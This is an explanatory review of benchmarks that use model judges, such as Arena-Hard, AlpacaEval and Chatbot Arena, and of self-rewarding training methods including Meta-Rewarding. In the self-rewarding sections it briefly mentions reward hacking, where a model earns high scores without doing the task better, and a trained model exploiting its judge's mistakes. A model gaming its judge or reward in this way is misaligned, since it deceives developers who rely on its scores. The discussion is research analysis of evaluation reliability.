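3. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt a point for each of seven qualities, such as specificity, complexity and the need for technical accuracy.
4. They discarded prompts with fewer than six points and topics with an average below five, and drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics.

The 500 prompts are mostly well-defined technical problems. Topics like "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored low, while game development and mathematical proofs scored high.

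The benchmark compares each model's answers with those of a baseline, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo by default, first writes its own solution and then chooses one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other. A clear loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow one. The judge sees each pair in both orders, so evaluating a model takes 1,000 judgments and costs about $20. A Bradley–Terry fit converts these judgments into a win rate against the baseline.

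The choice of prompts strongly affects how well a benchmark reproduces human rankings. Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The same judge scored both sets. The ranking from the selected prompts had a Spearman correlation of 91.5% with Chatbot Arena's, compared with only 45.5% for the random prompts.

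### Correlation, separability and agreement

Spearman's correlation is a lenient test when a benchmark ranks many models. Swapping the top two of 20 models lowers it only from 1 to about 0.9985, so a benchmark can put the best models in the wrong order and still correlate almost perfectly with human rankings. The correlation also doesn't account for how certain each score is.

Li and colleagues propose measures that take uncertainty into account. They randomly resampled each benchmark's judgments with replacement 100 times and recalculated the scores each time to get a 95% confidence interval for every model. Separability is the share of model pairs whose intervals do not overlap.

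On Arena-Hard's first leaderboard, Claude 3 Opus scored 60.4 (interval 57.1 to 62.8), Claude 3 Haiku 41.5 (38.7 to 44.0), and Llama 3 70B 41.1 (38.6 to 43.5). The benchmark separates Opus from the other two but can't separate Haiku from Llama.

Agreement with confidence intervals averages a benchmark's scores over every pair of models that Chatbot Arena separates. The benchmark gets 1 if it separates the pair in the same order, −1 if it does so in the opposite order, and 0 if it can't separate them. This measure is stricter than simple agreement between two raters, and it applies to whole models instead of single answers.

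Li and colleagues compared three benchmarks on 20 leading models from April 2024, which form 190 pairs:

| Measure | Arena-Hard | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation with Chatbot Arena | 93.2% | 91.9% | 89.9% |
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence intervals | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

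MT-Bench does nearly as well as the others on correlation but far worse on agreement. (The paper's text gives its agreement as 22.6%, but that is the separability figure.) With only 160 graded answers per model, MT-Bench separated 43 of the 190 pairs, and every other pair counted as zero. It ordered most of those 43 correctly, but Chatbot Arena separated 163 pairs, so MT-Bench's agreement would have been only about 26% even if all 43 had been correct.

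The Brier score supports this reading. It treats a benchmark's result for each pair of models as a forecast of which one ranks higher on Chatbot Arena, and averages the squared error of the forecast probabilities. A benchmark that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.25. MT-Bench has a lower, and so better, score than AlpacaEval because AlpacaEval more often gave a high probability to the wrong model.

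MT-Bench might have been good enough for choosing between very different models. It would be much less useful for comparing versions of one model after successive rounds of training, because the differences are usually small.

### The judge and the models both matter

Dubois and colleagues found that five models ranked in the same order on AlpacaEval whether the judge was GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus or Mistral Large. Mistral Large's win rate was 45.5% when it judged itself and 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge, but its rank was the same. Errors in individual scores can leave a ranking unchanged if the gaps between the models are wide enough.

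Arena-Hard was more sensitive to the choice of judge. When Claude 3 Opus replaced GPT-4 Turbo, agreement with Chatbot Arena dropped from 90.9% to 66.7%, although separability only fell from 87.4% to 83.7%. A benchmark can evidently separate models with confidence and still rank them in the wrong order. Yi-34B's score rose from 23.1 to 46.6. Li and colleagues read the verdicts and found that Claude 3 Opus was reluctant to call any answer much better than another, and treated errors in code and maths as minor even when they ruined the result. Combining GPT-4 Turbo with Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the best agreement, 91.5%, only slightly above GPT-4 Turbo alone.

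The choice of models has a similar effect. *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* (Raju, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared benchmarks on ten models from mid-2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Chatbot Arena separated all 45 pairs. Arena-Hard separated 80% of them and reached 75.5% agreement with Chatbot Arena, while length-controlled AlpacaEval separated 73.3% and reached 64.4%. These figures imply that Arena-Hard ordered about 35 pairs correctly and one wrongly, and AlpacaEval 31 correctly and two wrongly. As with MT-Bench, the benchmarks more often failed to separate two models than ranked them in the wrong order.

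Raju and colleagues also had to correct two biases in their judge, GPT-4o. If a user asked for an answer in Hungarian, it tended to prefer a detailed reply in English to a short one in Hungarian. On coding prompts, it favoured long explanations even when the code was worse. They added instructions to the judge's prompt to counter both biases. Neither length control nor a larger set of prompts would necessarily have fixed them.

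### Is Chatbot Arena a good yardstick?

All these comparisons treat Chatbot Arena's ranking as the truth. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the best-known challenge to that assumption, examined two million battles and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

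This practice inflates scores even if all the versions are equally good, because the highest of several noisy measurements is probably too high. To demonstrate this, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. They also simulated the advantage, but the paper reports its size inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 for twenty in another.

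In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators reject the simulation because it uses an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. They estimate the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and expect it to vanish as new votes come in. They also note that the confidence intervals of the two identical copies overlap. The intervals do overlap, but a developer who publishes only the best score is exploiting exactly this kind of noise. Eleven points raise a model's chance of winning a vote from 50% to less than 52%, which makes little difference to a comparison of 20 varied models. The gain could matter more at the very top, where the leader in November 2026 was only seven points ahead.

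A second criticism is that developers whose models appear more often on Chatbot Arena see more of its prompts, which they can use for training. Some prompts recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. To estimate the advantage, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures of data. With no Arena data, the model won 23.5% of Arena-Hard comparisons against Llama 3.1 8B. With 30% Arena data it won 42.7%, and with 70% it won 49.9%. Scores on the knowledge test MMLU changed little, at 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%.

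LMArena objected that a model judge had scored this test and that Arena-Hard is "not representative of Chatbot Arena". This defence is awkward because members of the Arena team had presented Arena-Hard as a cheap predictor of Chatbot Arena's ranking. Both positions could still be right, since a benchmark may predict human votes well until models are tuned to its prompts. The experiment can't settle this because people didn't vote on the three copies. Some of the gain may also have been real, as practice on users' questions should help a model answer similar ones.

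Developers can tune models to human voters too. The Arena operators said Meta should have been clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operators then added the publicly released version as a separate entry.

The ranking also depends on which models stay in the competition. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles. Meanwhile, users' requests kept changing, with Russian prompts growing from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that conditions stay the same. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

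LMArena's operators have since changed several methods. According to the site's *Leaderboard Changelog*, from September 2025 a model tested anonymously before release carried a "preliminary" tag until it had enough new votes. The operators also began removing votes from users with abnormal voting patterns. A new weighting scheme widened the confidence intervals and produced more ties, so the ranking is less likely to overstate differences between models but also less able to separate close rivals.

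### Adjusting human votes for style

People have some of the same weaknesses as model judges. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, explains the style-adjusted rankings that the Arena team published in August 2024. The team added the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, bold passages and lists to the Bradley–Terry regression, much as Dubois and colleagues had done for AlpacaEval. They divided the difference in length by the answers' combined length, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a difference of 0.33, while 520 against 500 counts as only 0.02.

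GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Length had by far the largest effect. The adjustment has the same limitation as AlpacaEval's, because a step-by-step answer may be both longer and better. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone.

Li and colleagues applied the same correction to Arena-Hard. Asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its uncorrected score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its corrected score from 41.7 to 39.8. When they controlled for style in both Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena's ranking on difficult English prompts, agreement and Spearman's correlation between the two both reached 98.6%. This is the best support for the claim that judges can reproduce human rankings, but the conditions were favourable because Arena-Hard's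 prompts came from Chatbot Arena and the same team built and adjusted both rankings.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* describes two more biases in human votes, which appeared in 2026 when the site began turning some ordinary chats into battles. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if the earlier part of the conversation came from the same company's model. Arena corrected for both by adding terms to its regression.

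Even flawless voting data would measure only what voters like. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2025) reports that model judges' preferences do not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A benchmark could therefore reproduce human rankings perfectly and still be a poor guide to other qualities that developers want.

### Judge-scored benchmarks in late 2026

The second version of Arena-Hard contains 500 new difficult prompts and 250 creative writing prompts, and scoring requires GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5, according to SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena*. LMArena's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists May 2025 as the dataset's last update. Wizwand's *arena hard* page, which collects published results, has entries for both versions, so researchers have continued to use the benchmark since its revision, though the list can't show how widely.

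It is unclear how well Arena-Hard or AlpacaEval separates the models of late 2026. The separability figures above all come from models released by mid-2024, and top scores were already close together soon afterwards. In the scores that Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page lists for 72 older models, third, fourth and fifth place lie between 0.714 and 0.716 on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence intervals on the first leaderboard typically extended about 0.02 on either side, ten times that gap. A fixed baseline makes the crowding worse as models improve, because several models that beat it on nearly every prompt will have almost the same win rate.

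Arena has begun to use signals other than votes. In June 2026 it launched a leaderboard for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, based on signals such as how often users download the resulting files or ask for another attempt. Another signal is the number of failed commands. Arena first detected these with simple rules, which sometimes mistook a search with no results for a failure. In October 2026 it replaced the rules with a model judge.

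## The view that a model can improve by training on its own judgments

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a model should train on its own judgments, even though wrong judgments that cancel out in a ranking still do harm in training.

Developers usually train a reward model on human preferences and then freeze it, so it doesn't improve as the chat model does. Yuan and colleagues also expected that a model better than people would need better feedback than people can give. They therefore had one model both answer prompts and judge the answers. Judging an answer is itself an instruction-following task, so training that makes a model better at following instructions may also make it a better judge. It could then label better preference pairs for training its next version. The argument depends on this transfer of skill, because nothing else in the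 training loop corrects poor judgments.

Earlier work had already trained models on a model's judgments. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, had a model pick the better of two answers according to short written principles, then used its choices to train a separate reward model for harmlessness. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared this kind of AI feedback with human feedback and found that human raters liked the resulting models about equally. Both projects kept the source of the reward fixed while the chat model trained, which Yuan and colleagues changed.

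### The starting examples

Yuan and colleagues began with Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta without any chat training. They took two sets of examples from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The first set contained 3,200 prompts with highly ranked human answers, and the second contained 1,630 examples of judging.

Open Assistant has rankings but no written grades, so the researchers had to make the judging examples. They trained a baseline model on the 3,200 answers alone and had it score other answers from the collection, with an explanation for each score. They kept the scores and explanations only when the scores put the answers in the same order as the human rankings. They also discarded some of the examples with the most common score, because the baseline gave so many answers a 4.

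Fine-tuning Llama 2 on both sets produced the first version, M1. Learning to judge had little effect on the quality of its answers, at least as rated by GPT-4, which chose M1's answer on 30.5% of test prompts and the baseline's on 30.9%.

### One round of the loop

The judging prompt describes an additive rubric, in which an answer collects up to five points:

1. It is relevant and gives the user some information.
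2. It deals with a large part of the request.
3. It covers the basics in a useful way.
4. It is direct, thorough and well organised, and reads as if an AI assistant wrote it.
5. It fits the question closely, shows expert knowledge and contains nothing superfluous.

The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total score. Each round follows iterative DPO, except that the model itself replaces the reward model. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, first writes new prompts modeled on eight examples. The current model then writes four answers to each prompt and scores each answer three times. The average scores determine which two answers form the preference pair. If all four averages are equal, the prompt produces no pair.

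Suppose a prompt asks how to keep basil alive indoors. With invented scores, the round might go like this:

| Answer | Three scores | Average | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: light, watering and pruning | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 | Chosen |
| B: light and watering only | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 | None |
| C: general advice on house plants | 3, 2, 3 | 2.67 | Rejected |
| D: correct but rambling | 4, 4, 4 | 4.00 | None |

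A, B and D all got 4 as their first score, and averaging three scores breaks the tie. DPO then makes A more probable relative to C. It ignores the size of the gap between them, 1.67 points, so a pair with averages of 4.33 and 4.00 would get the same kind of label. No person reads the answers, so training would push the model towards A's watering advice even if it would drown the plant.

Training on the first round's 3,964 pairs turned M1 into M2, and training on the second round's 6,942 turned M2 into M3. Neither round added human labels, but the process used other models. Llama 2-Chat wrote the prompts, and Meta had trained it on more than a million human preference annotations. Claude 2 compared successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) every 200 training steps to help decide when to stop each round. Llama 2-Chat may not be necessary, since M1, M2 and M3 could all write new prompts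 in a check of 30 cases, though M2 and M3 tended to go on and answer them.

### Win rates and answer length

On AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 9.94% for M1 to 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3. M3 finished above Claude 2 (17.19%) and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 (15.76%). Yuan and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the versions directly on 256 prompts, showing it each pair of responses in both orders. M2 beat M1 on 55.5% of the prompts and lost on 11.7%, while M3 beat M2 on 47.7% and lost on 12.5%, with the rest tied.

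The AlpacaEval win rates are not controlled for length, and the answers became much longer. Their average length grew from 1,092 (presumably characters) for M1 to 1,552 for M2 and 2,552 for M3, even though the rubric gives its fifth point only to answers with nothing superfluous. Yuan and colleagues acknowledged that length may have affected the results. The two rounds of self-rewarding raised the win rate by 10.5 points. For comparison, Dubois and colleagues had raised the June 2023 GPT-4's win rate by 7.4 points just by asking for more detail. Meta-Rewarding later added a rule to limit length when choosing preference pairs.

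The gains were also uneven across subjects. On MT-Bench, M3's average score for maths, coding and reasoning was 4.17 out of ten, up from 3.83 for M1, while its score for the other categories rose from 8.55 to 9.10. The method did not improve results on AlpacaEval's maths and logic prompts. Yuan and colleagues concluded that it mainly helps a model make better use of its existing knowledge.

Tests with an answer key give little sign of new knowledge:

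| Test | M1 | M2 | M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 57.5 | 54.5 | 53.1 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 35.5 | 33.1 | 31.9 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.7 |
| MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 69.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |

Yuan and colleagues describe the scores as roughly stable and note that Open Assistant's prompts have little to do with these tests. The declines are modest, and M3 still scored above the baseline's 50.7 on GSM8K. But three of these four scores fell while the win rate doubled, so a developer who looked only at the win rate would have missed the declines.

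The improvement depended on the rejected answers. When the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning on 11,254 answers that the model had given full marks, without any rejected ones, the resulting model beat the baseline on 29% of prompts and lost on 30%.

### Did the model become a better judge?

Yuan and colleagues also compared the scores each version of the model gave with human rankings that they had kept out of training, to test how well it judged responses.

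| Version | Agreement on pairs | Spearman's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, without judging examples | 65.1% | 0.253 |
| M1, with judging examples | 78.7% | 0.279 |
| M2, after one round | 80.4% | 0.331 |
| M3, after two rounds | 81.7% | 0.349 |

Agreement rose by 16.6 points. The judging examples, which the researchers had selected using human rankings, contributed 13.6 points, and the loop contributed 3.0. The held-out set seems to contain only about 500 pairs, so the loop's gain amounts to about 15 pairs and could partly be luck.

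Spearman's correlation rose by 0.026 with the judging examples and by 0.070 with the loop, a different pattern from agreement. Ties may explain the difference, because models trained without judging examples gave nearly everything a 4, and two equal scores can't match a human ranking. Some of the rise in agreement from 65.1% to 78.7% may therefore have come from the judge learning to spread out its scores. If so, the loop improved the judge more than the agreement figures suggest, though the correlation was still low at the end.

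Judging improved even though neither round included any judging examples. Yuan and colleagues think the model became better at following instructions in general, and that this improved its judging. Their argument depends on this transfer, but two rounds with one model are limited evidence for it.

The loop works much worse without the judging examples. When the researchers started from the baseline, so many scores were tied or unreadable that the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 pairs. The model still improved, but it ended far behind M3.

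The wording of the rubric mattered even more. Yuan and colleagues first tried a prompt from earlier work that also used a five-point scale but asked the judge to choose among five descriptions of quality. With that prompt, the baseline agreed with the human rankings on only 26.6% of pairs, compared with 65.1% with the additive rubric. Ties can't fully explain the low agreement, because Spearman's correlation was −0.18, so the judge tended to put the answers in the wrong order. Training on examples of judging might have made the model less sensitive to the wording, but the comparison covers only the baseline. A developer choosing between the two rubrics would have needed human rankings to discover that one of them ranked answers so poorly.

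### What human raters thought

Yuan and colleagues also rated some of the answers themselves. For 50 test prompts, three of them compared the baseline's answer with one from M1, M2 or M3 without knowing which model wrote which, and the majority vote decided the result. The table shows their verdicts alongside GPT-4's on all 256 prompts.

| Version against the baseline | People: wins and losses | GPT-4: wins and losses |
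|---|---|---|
| M1 | 28% and 46% | 30.5% and 30.9% |
| M2 | 56% and 20% | 49.2% and 14.5% |
| M3 | 66% and 18% | 62.5% and 9.8% |

Human raters and GPT-4 both judged that each round improved the model's answers. M3's lead among the human raters, 33 prompts to 9, is too large to be due to chance. But the raters had designed the method, and someone who knows that later versions write longer answers can often guess which version wrote each one. People also tend to prefer longer answers, as the early AlpacaEval data showed, so the human ratings can't show how much of the preference was for better content and how much was for length.

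In one experiment, Lee and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning, using its starting checkpoint as the judge. The judge rated each answer from 1 to 10, and the rating served directly as the reward. Human raters from outside the research team preferred the trained model's answers to the original's in 66% of comparisons on helpful dialogue. According to independent raters, then, a model can improve by training on its own judgments. Lee and colleagues kept the judge frozen, so their experiment doesn't show whether the judging can improve as well.

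### Later runs on newer models

Yuan and colleagues called their results preliminary because they had trained one model for a few rounds. They had not tested its safety or looked for reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high scores without doing the task better. They also expected the improvement to level off eventually.

In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the method on five newer models, with up to four rounds of DPO, as a baseline for their own variant. They reported length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, which address the most obvious objection to the original result, that longer responses may have inflated the win rates.

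| Model | Before the loop | Best round |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.7% | 25.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.7% | 19.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 20.0% | 35.6% |

Except in the smallest model, the gains are large and response length can't explain most of them. Llama 3.1 8B's scores on four tests with checkable answers also rose slightly, with GSM8K going from 53.0% to 55.0%.

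Another weakness of the experiment is that Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade the answers in their judging examples, and GPT-4o also scored the benchmarks. The models may have learned from the examples which answers GPT-4o scores highly, then trained themselves to produce such answers, which would have raised their benchmark scores. A benchmark with human raters would have ruled this out.

Wang and colleagues also replaced self-judging with Auto-J, a separate judge model. Llama 3.1 8B did about as well with the 6-billion-parameter version as when it judged itself, and clearly better with the 13-billion-parameter version. Self-judging is therefore hard to recommend when a stronger judge is available. These experiments don't test the case that interested Yuan and colleagues more, where no stronger judge is available. In the same runs, the difference in quality between chosen and rejected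 answers shrank ninefold, which may be one reason such loops stall.

Small models have particular trouble judging their own answers. *CREAM* (2024), which adds a consistency requirement to the loop, reports that 7-billion-parameter models ranked their own answers correctly no more than 70% of the time. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) finds a separate problem: the scores a model gives when prompted as a judge are inconsistent with the reward implied by its DPO training. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) offers mathematical guarantees for a related loop, but the reward in that loop is the probability the model assigns to its own answer, not a rubric score.

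Developers have also used the idea in large models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes using DeepSeek-V3's own votes, guided by written principles, as feedback on requests where no tool can check the answer. It reports a significant improvement in subjective evaluations, but not how much of it came from the votes. *Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* (2026) trains one model both to write research reports and to choose the criteria for grading them. As evaluator, the model earns a reward for criteria that lead to consistent reports, though consistent reports can still be wrong.

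### Judging one reasoning step at a time

Maths was the weak point of the original method. In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) thought that giving a long solution a single score was part of the problem. If a solution has nine good steps and one bad one, a mark out of five doesn't show which step is bad. In their version, the model compares individual steps.

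For each step of a solution, the model writes six candidates. Acting as judge, it compares them in pairs, and a candidate gets one point for every other candidate it beats. The best and worst candidates become a preference pair. The program adds the best one to the solution and repeats the process until the solution is complete. If all six candidates score the same, the program redoes the previous step. DPO then trains the model to prefer the better step, given the problem and the steps so far.

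Zhang and colleagues tried this on two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 7 and 72 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each on about 29,000 worked solutions and 4,200 examples of judging steps, then ran three rounds on 400, 800 and 1,200 problems. They compared the method with ordinary self-rewarding, which scores whole solutions. The table gives average accuracy on six maths tests.

| Model and method | Before the loop | After three rounds |
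|---|---|---|
| 7B, whole solutions | 51.9% | 53.1% |
| 7B, single steps | 51.3% | 55.7% |
| 72B, whole solutions | 57.1% | 55.8% |
| 72B, single steps | 55.9% | 60.6% |

These results come from tests with correct answers, so the scores don't depend on a model judge's preferences, as AlpacaEval scores do. They are the clearest sign that training a model on its own judgments can improve more than its style.

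The averages overstate the improvement because two of the six tests are small, with 30 questions from the AIME competition and 40 from the AMC. The 72B model got three more questions right on the AIME and five more on the AMC, and those eight questions account for about four-fifths of its average gain. On the four larger tests, judging steps still raised accuracy more than judging whole solutions did. The average gains were 2.6 points versus 0.9 for the 7B model, and 1.3 versus 0.2 for the 72B model.

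The model also learned to write fewer but longer steps. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the 72B model's average solution fell from 8.4 steps to 5.5, while the average step grew from 61 to 97 units of length. Total solution length hardly changed, so longer solutions don't explain the gain.

In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o judge maths by comparing two steps and by scoring whole solutions. Its agreement with people was 0.88 for comparisons and 0.32 for scores. Part of that gap is probably an artefact, because choosing between two options is easier to get right by chance than matching a score. GPT-4o was also more consistent when comparing steps, at 0.84 against 0.72.

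The models did not get better at judging during the rounds of training on their own judgments. On 500 held-out pairs of steps, the 7B model's accuracy rose from 57.2% to 92.8% after training on the initial examples and was 92.2% after three rounds. The 72B model went from 73.4% to 95.6% and finished at 95.6%. Almost all of the upward trend in judging ability that Zhang and colleagues describe came before the models had trained on any of their own judgments.

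To make those initial examples, Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on PRM800K, a large set of human labels for individual reasoning steps, and used it to find pairs of good and bad steps. OpenAI's o1 then compared the steps in each pair, in both orders, and explained its choice. The researchers kept only the pairs where o1 chose the same step both times and agreed with the reward model. The models then improved at maths by training on their own judgments, but they had learned to judge from human labels and a stronger model.

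## The view that the judge must be trained too: Meta-Rewarding

Self-Rewarding assumes that a model will get better at judging as a side effect of training on better answers, but there is little evidence that it does. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, consider this assumption the method's main weakness. An actor learns only what its judge rewards. They argue that if the judge doesn't get better, the actor will soon stop improving or learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

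They therefore give the model a third role, meta-judge, in which it reads two of its own judgments of the same answer and decides which is more accurate. The model trains on these decisions too. Four of the eight researchers had also worked on Self-Rewarding. An earlier version of the paper, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), called their diagnosis a hypothesis. The published version states it as fact, although the results are the same.

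Wang and colleagues, who ran Self-Rewarding on five newer models, think instead that such loops stall because the chosen and rejected answers become too similar to learn from. Without changing the judge, they took rejected answers from an earlier version of the model and chosen answers from a later one. This method reached a win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval, against 19.7% for ordinary Self-Rewarding. A weak judge is therefore unlikely to be the only cause.

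### One round with three roles

Wu and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. They first fine-tuned it on Self-Rewarding's judging examples, so human rankings again helped to shape the judge before the loop began. They also reused the additive five-point rubric and drew on 20,000 prompts that Llama 2-Chat had written. The loop ran for four rounds:

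1. Answer: the model writes seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts.
2. Judge: it scores each answer 11 times, and the average of the readable scores becomes the answer's reward.
3. Pair the answers: a rule that considers both score and length picks a chosen and a rejected answer.
4. Meta-judge: for one answer to each prompt, the model compares its 11 judgments with one another. The best and the worst form a preference pair of judgments.
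5. Train: DPO runs on both kinds of pair, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Step 4 took place only in rounds 1 and 2. In rounds 3 and 4, the model trained only on pairs of answers, as in Self-Rewarding.

One round involves about 35,000 answers and 385,000 judgments. The researchers chose 11 judgments per answer because, in early experiments, more judgments did not bring the scores closer to human judgments. Human labels therefore influenced the design, though the loop doesn't use them.

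### A rule against long answers

To keep answers from getting longer as they did in Self-Rewarding, Wu and colleagues treat all answers with nearly the best score as equally good and choose the shortest. Among answers with nearly the worst score, they reject the longest.

A tier parameter $\rho$, between 0 and 1, defines "nearly". If $S_{\max}$ and $S_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest average scores for a prompt, the two tiers are

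$$\text{top: } S \ge (1-\rho)\,S_{\max} + \rho\,S_{\min} \qquad \text{bottom: } S \le (1-\rho)\,S_{\min} + \rho\,S_{\max}$$

Suppose the best answer scores 4.8, the worst 3.0, and $\rho$ is 0.4. The top tier then starts at 0.6 × 4.8 + 0.4 × 3.0 = 4.08, and the bottom tier ends at 3.72. With invented lengths, the seven answers might look like this:

| Answer | Average score | Characters | Use with $\rho = 0$ | Use with $\rho = 0.4$ |
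|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,600 | Chosen | None |
| B | 4.5 | 2,100 | None | None |
| C | 4.2 | 1,500 | None | Chosen |
| D | 3.9 | 1,800 | None | None |
| E | 3.6 | 2,400 | None | Rejected |
| F | 3.3 | 1,200 | None | None |
| G | 3.0 | 900 | Rejected | None |

Setting $\rho$ to 0 switches the rule off, and the model learns from a pair in which the better answer is almost three times as long as the worse one. With $\rho$ at 0.4, the better answer is 900 characters shorter than the worse one. But the gap between their quality scores also shrinks from 1.8 to 0.6, so a noisy judge is more likely to have put the pair in the wrong order.

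The 2024 version of *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that the rule controls length. In the last round of a Self-Rewarding run, raising $\rho$ from 0 to 0.3 cut the average answer from 2,063 characters to 1,806. The ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 36.1% to 32.0%, while the length-controlled rate rose slightly, from 34.7% to 35.8%. A cruder filter based on a 2,500-character limit reached a length-controlled rate of only 32.9%.

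### Making preference pairs out of judgments

For each prompt, the researchers select the answer whose 11 scores vary most, because the judge is least certain about it. If the same answer gets a 2 and a 5, at least one of those scores must be wrong.

The meta-judge reads the user's prompt, the answer, the rubric and two of the judgments. It explains which judgment applies the rubric more accurately, then names a winner. Eleven judgments form 55 pairs, and the model compares each pair in both orders, which makes 110 comparisons for each set of judgments. A round can require 550,000 comparisons.

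Wu and colleagues also weight each win by position. If $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the numbers of wins for judgments in first and second place, a win from each place counts for

$$\omega_1 = \frac{w_2}{w_1 + w_2} \qquad \omega_2 = \frac{w_1}{w_1 + w_2}$$

Suppose the judgment shown first wins 60% of the time. A win then counts 0.4 if the winner was shown first and 0.6 if it was shown second. A judgment that beats another in both orders earns a full point. If each wins once when shown first, both earn 0.4. The weights don't change which judgment comes out ahead in a pair, but they make split verdicts count for less when position explains them. If the meta-judge always picked the judgment shown first, every win would correctly count for nothing.

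The researchers then fit an Elo score to each judgment using the Bradley–Terry formula, as is done for ranking chat models. The highest-scoring judgment became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The meta-judge favoured long judgments, much as judges favour long answers, so they dropped pairs whose chosen judgment exceeded 1,100 characters in round 1 or 1,000 in round 2.

DPO treats these pairs like any others. The prompt is a request to judge an answer, and training makes the preferred judgment more likely. But no pair in the loop trains the meta-judge, so its skill can improve only as a side effect of the other training. Wu and colleagues thought relying on such a side effect was inadequate for the judge.

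### Win rates with and without the meta-judge

The table compares Meta-Rewarding with a Self-Rewarding run on the same model. AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates.

| Stage | AlpacaEval, Self-Rewarding | AlpacaEval, Meta-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, Self-Rewarding | Arena-Hard, Meta-Rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.9% | 22.9% | 20.6% | 20.6% |
| After judging examples | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
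| Round 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| Round 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| Round 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| Round 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

The rise from 22.9% to 39.4% is large, and the answers grew by only about 100 characters, to 2,003. A similar iterative method called SPPO reached 38.8% with the same starting model, but it used a separate reward model trained on a large set of human and GPT-4 data. A separate reward model isn't always better, however. When Wu and colleagues used Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, to choose the pairs of answers in round 1, the win rate was only 24.6%, perhaps because that model favours long answers.

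Self-Rewarding alone, without a meta-judge, accounts for 12.6 of the 16.5 points of improvement. The remaining four points are the main evidence for Meta-Rewarding. Its lead was 0.6 points after round 3, and nearly all the rest appeared in round 4, two rounds after the judge's training had stopped. A better judge could have a delayed effect, since its scores still determined the training pairs in rounds 3 and 4. Chance could also contribute. Wu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for AlpacaEval, and with 805 prompts the standard error of an ordinary win rate near 39% can be as large as 1.7 points.

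Besides the meta-judge, the two runs differed in length control. Wu and colleagues describe the comparison run as Self-Rewarding with their length control, but their training details list a $\rho$ of 0 for its first three rounds and 0.1 for the fourth. For Meta-Rewarding they used 0, 0.32, 0.32 and 0.4. They may have used as much length control as each run needed, since both ended with answers of about 2,000 characters. The Self-Rewarding run with $\rho$ at 0.3 in round 4 reached only 35.8%, so the final setting probably doesn't explain the gap. A run with the stronger setting from round 2 onwards would have been a cleaner test.

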